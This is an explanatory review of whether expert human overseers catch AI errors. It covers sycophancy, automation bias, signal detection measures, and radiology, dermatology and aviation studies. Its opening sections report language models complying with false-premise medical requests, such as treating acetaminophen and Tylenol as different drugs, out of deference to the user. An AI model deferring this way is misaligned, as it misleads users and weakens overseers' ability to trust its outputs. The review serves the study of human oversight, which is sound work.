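# Overseer expertise and the detection of sycophantic AI errors

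## What does it take for an overseer to catch an AI error?

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews what an AI system produces and can correct or stop it before it does harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept, correct or reject an output, such as a radiologist with a flagged scan or a patient at home with a chatbot's reply. Domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the output, should help the overseer, but how much it helps is an empirical question.

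Suppose a patient asks a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in much of the world), so the question rests on a false premise. A pharmacist would notice the mistake, but a patient who doesn't know that the two names mean the same drug would have no reason to doubt a fluent reply on the advantages of acetaminophen. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When helpfulness backfires*. They sent requests of this kind to five language models, using 50 pairs of brand and generic names. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 complied with all 50, although earlier tests had shown that they could match such names almost perfectly. When the prompt added that the model could refuse and told it to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

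Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the case is still instructive. The model had the fact that would have corrected the user, yet its answer followed the user's mistake, and only a reader who already knew the fact could see at a glance that something was wrong.

### Sycophancy, automation bias and scalable oversight

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user in ways that reduce accuracy. Models learn it partly from training on human approval. Published definitions differ mostly on borderline cases. The popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to favour answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves towards that cue, and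 as a result it loses some independent judgment or omits a correction that the user needed. By that definition, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, but politeness, or agreement with a user who is right, does not count.

A sycophantic error is a narrower kind of error, a wrong output that the model produces *because* it matches what the user believes or wants to hear. This cause is hard to establish from a single answer, since a model that doesn't know the subject may also repeat the user's mistake. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) addresses this by first asking the question neutrally. It counts repeating the user's false claim as sycophantic agreement only if the model answered the neutral version correctly, a comparison that few overseers make during routine work.

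Many confident errors have nothing to do with the user's opinions. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that one of Google's AI search summaries told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could be really dangerous. Google disputes the reporting and says that many of the examples rested on incomplete screenshots. A specialist would object to that advice just as a pharmacist would object to the Tylenol answer. But the Tylenol answer repeats something the lay reader already believes, which may make it more convincing to them.

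Experts may also get sycophantic answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as one case of models revising their answers to fit whatever is in the conversation, and finds that models do this more when a claim's source is described as more reliable. If the same is true when users mention their credentials, models would agree more with a professional's mistakes than with a beginner's.

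Automation bias is a person's tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, whereas sycophancy is a property of the model. The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides it into commission errors, where a person acts on wrong machine advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

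One of Skitka's experiments shows both. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these, although they had been told that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it.

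The same pattern appears in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no alerting software. Accepting a chatbot's false statement is a commission error, while failing to notice that its summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy is an omission error. The missing allergy is probably harder to catch, since no sentence on the screen is false.

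All of this assumes that the overseer could judge the output, given enough care. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI reliably on tasks they cannot fully judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions, which differ on what makes supervision hard. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making good use of limited human oversight in training, where the difficulty is a shortage of expert time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) considered systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires, in which case experts may be outmatched too. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

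### Four things that studies call expertise

Researchers who study whether experts catch more errors define "expert" differently, so two studies can seem to contradict each other when they measured different things.

The easiest way to measure an overseer's expertise is by years of practice, or by job grade as a proxy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a mammography experiment that grouped its readers this way. More experienced readers have more knowledge, but they also have more seniority and habits that formed before the AI was introduced.

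Measured skill is a score on the same kind of task, done without help. It is the most relevant measure of expertise and the hardest to collect, but it may not capture how well someone checks an AI's work. In its literature review, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Riedl and Weidmann which found that a person's ability with an AI is a distinct trait from their ability alone. A good diagnostician may therefore not be equally good at checking a machine's diagnoses.

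Self-rated skill is what people report about themselves. Peh and colleagues treat it as a different construct from the skill itself, and they cite a systematic review that found 16 scales of "AI literacy", only three of which asked anyone to perform anything. (They work for an institute that is developing a commercial performance test, so they have an interest in finding the existing scales wanting. The count, though, is someone else's.)

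Overseers can also be trained in AI and learn, for instance, that language models invent facts. Employers may hope that this training will substitute for domain expertise. Peh and colleagues observe that knowing models invent facts does not ensure that people will catch an invented fact in their own work under time pressure. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training were still misled by erroneous model advice. This result alone does not show that the training is useless, since untrained physicians might have done worse.

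### Checking, noticing and acting

Knowledge does nothing for an overseer who never looks. To catch an error in any deliberate way, a person has to examine the output closely enough for the error to show, recognise that something is wrong, and then reject or correct it. As probabilities:

P(catch) = P(check) × P(notice, given a check) × P(act, given noticing)

Suppose an overseer checks 60% of wrong outputs, notices the error in 70% of those, and acts on 80% of the errors they notice. Their catch rate is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34, or about one error in three, even though they do reasonably well at every step. These numbers are illustrative. No experiment produced them, and few experiments measure the steps separately. The same calculation shows how far expertise can raise the catch rate. If this overseer noticed every error in the outputs they checked, the rate would rise only to 0.48. An expert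 who notices 95% of errors but checks only 40% of wrong outputs, perhaps because the system has a good record, would have a catch rate of 0.30 if they also acted on 80% of the errors they noticed, which is lower than the less knowledgeable overseer's 0.34.

Whether a person checks depends a good deal on circumstances. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency occurs when operators handle several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Checking can also make up for missing knowledge. The patient in the Tylenol case could have read the active ingredient off the packet. But people look things up when they have doubts, and beginners have less knowledge that could raise a doubt, so in practice checking is hard to separate from noticing.

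An overseer who suspects an error may still find it hard to act. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose AI system gives a patient with chest pain a 76% chance of having condition A. The doctor believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist, and A fits the symptoms well enough. But the patient has condition E, for which the treatment for A is very risky. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. A junior doctor who privately doubts the diagnosis could well accept it anyway.

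Gaube and colleagues divide the requirements slightly differently. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible at the time. The first condition matters because some errors leave no trace in what the overseer can see, and neither diligence nor knowledge of the subject will help catch them.

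The wrong output goes through whichever step fails, so the result alone doesn't show which one did. Skitka raised this problem about commission errors, asking whether people never look for the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. The distinction matters for expertise because the four measures probably affect different steps. Skill in the subject should help most with noticing. Seniority may make it easier to act, and a warning that models invent things may lead people to check more without making them better at seeing what is wrong.

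### Why a catch rate alone misleads

An overseer can also stop a wrong output by rejecting it without noticing anything wrong with it. Someone who distrusts the AI enough will reject many wrong outputs, but also many correct ones. So the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, should be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

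Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for exactly this kind of error detection. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, a general readiness to reject. The usual measure of sensitivity is

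d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% sits in the middle, at 0; 10% sits 1.28 standard deviations below it. The underlying picture is that every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for outputs that really are wrong, and the overseer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. In the basic version of the model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the overseer cannot tell the two sorts of output apart.

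Take 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and three imaginary overseers.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | Errors left among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.76 | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| Expert | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.53 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Rejects half of everything | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

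The novice's d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76, and the expert's is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Distrust can look like expertise when only catch rates are measured, and Peh and colleagues write that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Someone who rejects half of all outputs at random catches nearly as many errors as the expert, but the outputs they accept contain the same proportion of errors as the original hundred. The novice could match the expert's 12 catches by becoming more suspicious, but at the same sensitivity would then reject about 25 correct outputs instead of 8.

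Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for how suspicious an overseer should be: multiply the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones by the ratio of the stakes in handling a right output to the stakes in handling a wrong one. The result is the threshold for rejecting an output, meaning how many times likelier the overseer's impression must be to come from a wrong output than from a right one. With 80 right outputs, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, the threshold is 4. It falls to 1 if letting an error through matters four times as much as discarding good work. If the stakes are equal but only one output in 100 is wrong, it rises to 99. A catch rate that drops as models improve may therefore reflect a sensibly higher threshold rather than a lapse in skill.

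Many experiments give each participant only a few wrong outputs. A participant who catches three out of three has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The common correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, making the rate 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Experiments also differ in whether they score acceptance or rejection. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is following correct advice and a "false alarm" is following incorrect advice, so the catch rate is one minus the false alarm rate. Both scoring methods give the same d′.

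That paper also gives a formula for how often a person with an AI adviser ends up right. It adds the probabilities of three cases: both are right; the person is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice; the person is wrong and accepts the AI's right advice. The case in which both are wrong adds nothing, however good the person is at spotting bad advice. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 6 outputs in 100. This share is larger with a sycophantic AI, which is more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong. Domain expertise reduces it, because an expert overseer's own first judgment is wrong less often.

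## Do experienced clinicians reject wrong machine advice more often?

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest tests of whether expertise helps. Researchers can gather images with a settled diagnosis, show the same ones to clinicians with different levels of experience, and decide in advance which of the machine's suggestions will be wrong. The advice is also simple, usually a category, a probability or a mark on a scan. In nearly all of these experiments, more experienced clinicians rejected wrong suggestions more often than less experienced ones. But the experienced clinicians still followed many wrong suggestions, often around half, and in some studies they seem to have rejected the others more from general distrust of the machine than from an ability to spot its mistakes.

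### A mammography experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. They were shown a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. All the suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, a training set, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. For the next 40, 12 suggestions were wrong.

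RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, lists 11 inexperienced readers, 11 moderately experienced ones and only five very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

| Readers | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
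| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's advice was right, the groups' accuracy was within three percentage points, so a hospital that compared its radiologists only on those cases would see almost no difference between a beginner and someone with 15 years of practice. On the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, the very experienced readers averaged only about 5.5 correct ratings, compared with 3.0 for the middle group and 2.4 for the beginners. The drop in accuracy from right to wrong advice was about three fifths as large for the very experienced readers as for the beginners. Dratsch told RSNA that it was surprising to find even highly experienced radiologists affected.

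The moderately experienced group did barely better than the beginners, so if practice explains these results, most of its benefit came late, though that pattern rests on five people. Experience seems to have helped earlier with one kind of error. When the system suggested a category that was too high, beginners averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

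The veterans appear to have recognised bad advice. If they had simply paid less attention to all advice, they should also have departed from the system's correct suggestions more often, but they didn't. Despite right advice, the least experienced readers gave a wrong rating in 20.3% of cases, the middle group in 18.7% and the veterans in 17.7%. If those figures are treated as false alarm rates, and correct ratings despite wrong advice as catch rates, d′ is about 0 for the beginners, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the veterans. The beginners departed from good suggestions about as often as they corrected bad ones. These values are probably a little low, because a reader who rejected a wrong category and then chose a different wrong one counts as having missed the error.

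One weakness is that the study compares two different sets of mammograms, rather than the same mammograms with and without advice. If the 12 cases with wrong advice happened to be harder, accuracy on them would have been lower anyway, and experienced readers might have done better than less experienced ones without being any more likely to resist wrong advice.

Sánchez adds that the tool was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The error rate matters a great deal for estimating how many patients a real system would harm. The high rate in the study may also have raised the readers' catch rate, since people have less reason to be suspicious when errors are rare.

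### Why the size of the drop can mislead

It is tempting to compare groups by how far their accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. But accuracy with right advice is one minus the false alarm rate, and accuracy with wrong advice is roughly the catch rate, so

drop = 1 − false alarm rate − catch rate

Anyone who rejects more advice of every kind will therefore have a smaller drop, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. This makes little difference among the mammogram readers, whose false alarm rates were nearly equal, but it changes the answer in other studies.

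In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians in the second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

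Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling good advice from bad, although both groups' accuracy fell by a similar amount when the advice was wrong, about 40 points for radiologists and 38 for the others. Among radiologists, 28% diagnosed both misadvised cases correctly and 28% got both wrong, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. The rest got one right, so radiologists caught about 50% of the errors and the others about 38%. Adding back the drops gives accuracies of roughly 90% and 75% with right advice, and so false alarm rates (right advice rejected) of 10% and 25%. The resulting d′, which measures how well each group told right advice from wrong, is about 1.3 for radiologists and 0.4 for the others. The drops don't show this difference because radiologists caught more errors and also rejected less good advice.

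Gaube and colleagues called the physicians who never overcame wrong advice "susceptible", and found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who these physicians were. This may be because the physicians differed little in susceptibility. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, which is close to what happened. Each person saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is enough to compare large groups but not to identify gullible individuals.

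Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings didn't differ significantly by label. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, so any distrust the radiologists felt towards AI doesn't explain why they caught wrong advice more often.

### How often do people give up a right answer?

Researchers can tell whether wrong advice changed someone's mind only if they have that person's answer from before the advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) collected such answers from 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants classified each of 21 eardrum photographs as showing a normal eardrum, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then classified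 the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities from an invented AI. The probabilities favoured the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and a wrong one on three.

The researchers measured automation bias using only cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI then suggested a wrong answer. They divided the number of right answers that participants gave up by the number they kept. Across all participants, this was 174 divided by 148, or 1.2. The ratio fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work.

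The most experienced physicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong advice, although Hedman and colleagues write that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their ratio of 0.9 is below 1, but it still means that they gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept. Their accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points than the students', which went from 35% to 17%. The physicians started with more right answers, so they lost a smaller proportion of them.

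The same study also counted how often people who had answered incorrectly on their own switched to the AI's correct answer. The percentages below are conversions of both sets of ratios.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone on the 3 misadvised images | Accuracy with wrong advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 42% | about 48% |
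| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 45% | about 50% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | about 48% | about 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 53% | about 60% |

Experienced physicians kept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than beginners did. Stubbornness alone can't explain this, because it would have made them keep more of both. One likely reason is that a beginner's right answer is more often a guess, and people give up guesses easily. With only three options, many guesses must have been right by luck.

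Bad advice clearly caused some of the switching, but not all of it. Participants gave up 54% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but they also changed 9% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI agreed, perhaps because they saw each image for only 30 seconds and had been unsure from the start. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, with unaided accuracy of 41%, against 67% on the others.

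The results also depended heavily on what participants knew before they saw any advice. Participants received wrong advice 777 times. In 455 of those cases their initial diagnosis was already wrong, and they corrected it only 44 times. So in most cases where the final diagnosis was wrong, the participant had been wrong before seeing the advice. Greater diagnostic skill would have prevented many of these errors, whatever the physician's attitude to AI.

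### Dermatologists who hardly listened

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar two-step test with 223 dermatologists, who averaged 15 years of experience. The dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time. On its own, this would be a much better result than the Swedish physicians'.

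But when the dermatologists had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. They switched slightly more often, 14.4% of the time, when they disagreed with the AI and it was wrong. Using the AI improved their accuracy by one percentage point. However, Küper and colleagues report that overall reliance was stronger for correct advice, though the difference was very small. This group's high rate of catching wrong advice seems to come mainly from sticking to their first answers.

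More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. That isn't clearly an advantage, because the group as a whole was already ignoring most of the AI's good advice. Ignoring the AI does little harm to dermatologists who are more accurate than it is, but those who are less accurate miss corrections they need.

General practitioners rarely rejected wrong advice in a small survey that also used skin lesions. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 GPs the output of a fictitious AI. Right advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it. Those with knowledge of dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The 10% is far below the dermatologists' 85.6%, but the dermatologists' figure covers only cases in which they had already been right, whereas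 the 10% covers all the GPs, including any who would have misdiagnosed the lesion alone.

In a study of autism referrals, experienced clinicians seemed to distrust a tool so much that they lost its benefits. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to each decide on four children's records. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training decided correctly 67% of the time and trainees never did. When the suggestion was right, the trained clinicians were correct only 56% of the time, compared with 69% for the trainees. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as productive scepticism among the trained clinicians that could sometimes become excessive.

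The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The 67% is four decisions out of six, and the trainees' 0% is none out of four. If one trainee had decided differently, their figure would have been 25%. When the advice was right, the groups differed by two decisions out of 16.

One of the two cases with wrong advice was also flawed, because the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw that case with the software decided correctly, compared with three of the six who saw it without. We can learn little about expertise from this result, but it suggests that some clinicians will follow a tool's wrong advice, or reach the same wrong conclusion by themselves, even when the record contains the answer.

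### Errors from real systems

When researchers invent an AI's mistakes, they choose which cases it gets wrong and how plausible the mistakes look. Two studies instead used real systems, whose errors nobody planned, and also found that experienced readers were more resistant to wrong advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on MRI scans. Each radiologist read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Residents with less than a year of neuroradiology confidently rated 63% of these features as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23% when they saw the software's marks. Board-certified radiologists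 went from 60% to 47%, a change that was not statistically significant. Board-certified neuroradiologists stayed at 63%.

The neuroradiologists probably used the software to some extent, since their average reading time fell from about 154 seconds to 118 with it. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they used it, because they already found 94% of the aneurysms without it, which left little room for improvement, and 97% with it. They saved time without accepting more false marks. The residents gained more from the software, going from finding 69% of the aneurysms to finding all of them. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be chance. Each group had only three readers, and all six had been told to look at the software's marks before the scan itself.

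Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students to judge whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They judged the images first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict. The model had performed well on its own test data but poorly on images from a hospital, and it was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and radiographers' by 4.3 (from 68.6% to 64.3%). When it was right, the two groups gained about equally (13.0 and 14.7 points). Radiographers again seem to have been better at telling wrong advice from right, rather than more distrustful of the AI in general.

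This study is weak evidence, however. Each participant saw three examinations, so the final figures for wrong advice come from 53 student decisions and 39 radiographer decisions, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Many people took part on their phones. Without the AI's advice, both groups were *more* accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, whereas in the eardrum study people were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. An overseer will find it much easier to correct a machine that fails on easy cases than one that fails on cases people also find hard, so this study may overstate how well either group would do elsewhere.

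### Partial influence and low error rates

Many judgments in medicine are estimates rather than choices between categories, and wrong advice can shift an estimate without replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did so alone and then, after two weeks, with an AI's estimate on display. A common measure for this sort of task is the weight of advice:

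weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. This is anchoring, a pull towards a number someone has already seen. Anchoring isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both. The AI did improve the pathologists' performance overall.

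Pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided estimates. But the analysis measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, regardless of whether it was right. Moving less reduces the influence of good and bad estimates equally, so this finding doesn't show that the experienced pathologists were better at recognising errors.

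The study also reports a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct independent assessment. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% across other medical specialties. These rates are far lower than in the mammography results, where even the best group got more than half of the misadvised cases wrong. However, they depend heavily on how often the AI errs and on what they count. In the eardrum study, participants abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3% of all their decisions, but in 54% of the decisions where that could have happened. The 54% figure is more useful for judging how well an overseer catches errors, though the 3% figure is closer to what a patient would want to know about a given tool.

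Low error rates also explain how clinicians can be quite bad at catching an AI's mistakes and still do better with it than without it. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some of the AI's errors, but not often enough to cancel its benefits.

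### Years of practice and measured skill

Almost all of these studies sort clinicians by years of experience, job title or training, which are imperfect measures of skill. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians with years of experience may not have spent them examining ears. Working alone, their physicians with up to five years of experience did slightly worse than the medical students (61% against 64%). Among Gaube's radiologists, more experience was associated with more accurate diagnoses overall, but not with lower susceptibility to wrong advice.

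*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) measured skill directly and found that the best readers did worse with computer help. It reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without computer-aided detection. This older kind of software marks suspicious areas on the image and leaves the decision to the reader. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average, and no sign that the software affected more and less able readers differently.

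The reanalysis scored each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers they recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases they recalled. It rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it unaided. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. Unaided, those six had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. The drop would have left them at about 26% with the software, eliminating their advantage.

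A plausible explanation is that the software helped least with the difficult cancers, where skill mattered most. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. A skilled reader who might have found a subtle cancer without the software could have taken the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there, which would be an omission error. But when Povyakalo and colleagues separately analysed the cancers that the software had marked correctly and those it hadn't, they found no significant effect in either group, so their data don't confirm this explanation.

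Luck could also account for part of the loss. The researchers chose the cut-off between "more" and "less" skilled after seeing where the software appeared to do harm. The top six of 50 readers were probably lucky as well as skilled, so their scores would tend to fall on another reading even if the software did nothing. The researchers doubt that this had much influence, because overall skill correlated only weakly with the share of cancers a reader detected. But they calculated skill from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so luck could have raised both.

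A more recent experiment supports the idea that a missing mark can mislead capable readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader detected 71% unaided and only 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had failed to flag them, so the failure seems to begin with checking. With only ten readers and a set of cases deliberately rich in AI errors, the study can't show whether this effect is largest for the most skilled readers, as the older reanalysis suggests.

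## Does professional experience protect pilots and other operators?

Psychologists first studied automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s, as airliners came to depend more on computers. In a simulator, they could stage a false warning while the other instruments were correct, then see whether people followed the warning or the instruments. Professional pilots also followed false warnings, even ones they knew how to check. It is harder to tell whether they do so less often than novices, because few of these studies gave both groups the same task.

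### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During the simulation, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway.

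The stakes may excuse some of this. An airliner can fly with one engine off, but a fire can destroy it, so a pilot has good reason to accept a fire warning on weak evidence. Still, the pilots had relevant knowledge that they didn't use. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

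Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Experience may even have worked against them, since someone who knows what normally accompanies an engine fire can fill in the missing signs without looking. The experiment had no novices for comparison, so this is a guess.

Equipment also matters. Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

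### Practice, instruction and a second person

People can evidently rely too much on an automated aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's simulated flight task followed most of the aid's false directives, yet their average guess was that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six false directives, and only one followed none.

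The pilots faced an engine fire, while the students pressed buttons in response to gauges and map markers. Because the tasks differed, the pilots' worse result does not show that experience does harm.

Skitka then tested whether instruction or a colleague would help, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group heard that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, another heard that they must, and a third heard an explanation of automation bias and both kinds of error. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

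Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.84 for those who could verify directives and 3.31 for those who had to. The three groups therefore caught about 57%, 36% and 45% of the false directives, respectively. The experiment counted only omission and commission errors, so the trained students may have become more suspicious of every directive without getting better at spotting the false ones. The training did not reduce omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirm in their journal article on the experiment. A warning about false messages gives people a reason to check each message they receive, but nothing prompts them to check when a message is missing.

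Pairs did no better than individuals. Participants caught about 46% of the false directives overall, so two people checking independently at that rate should have caught about 71% between them. However, the researchers gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. A second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

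Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. The crew experiment fits that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate", since one form of training did reduce commission errors. Evidence that experts are susceptible also doesn't show that they are *as* susceptible as novices. The clinical experiments, which gave both groups the same cases, mostly found that experienced people caught more errors.

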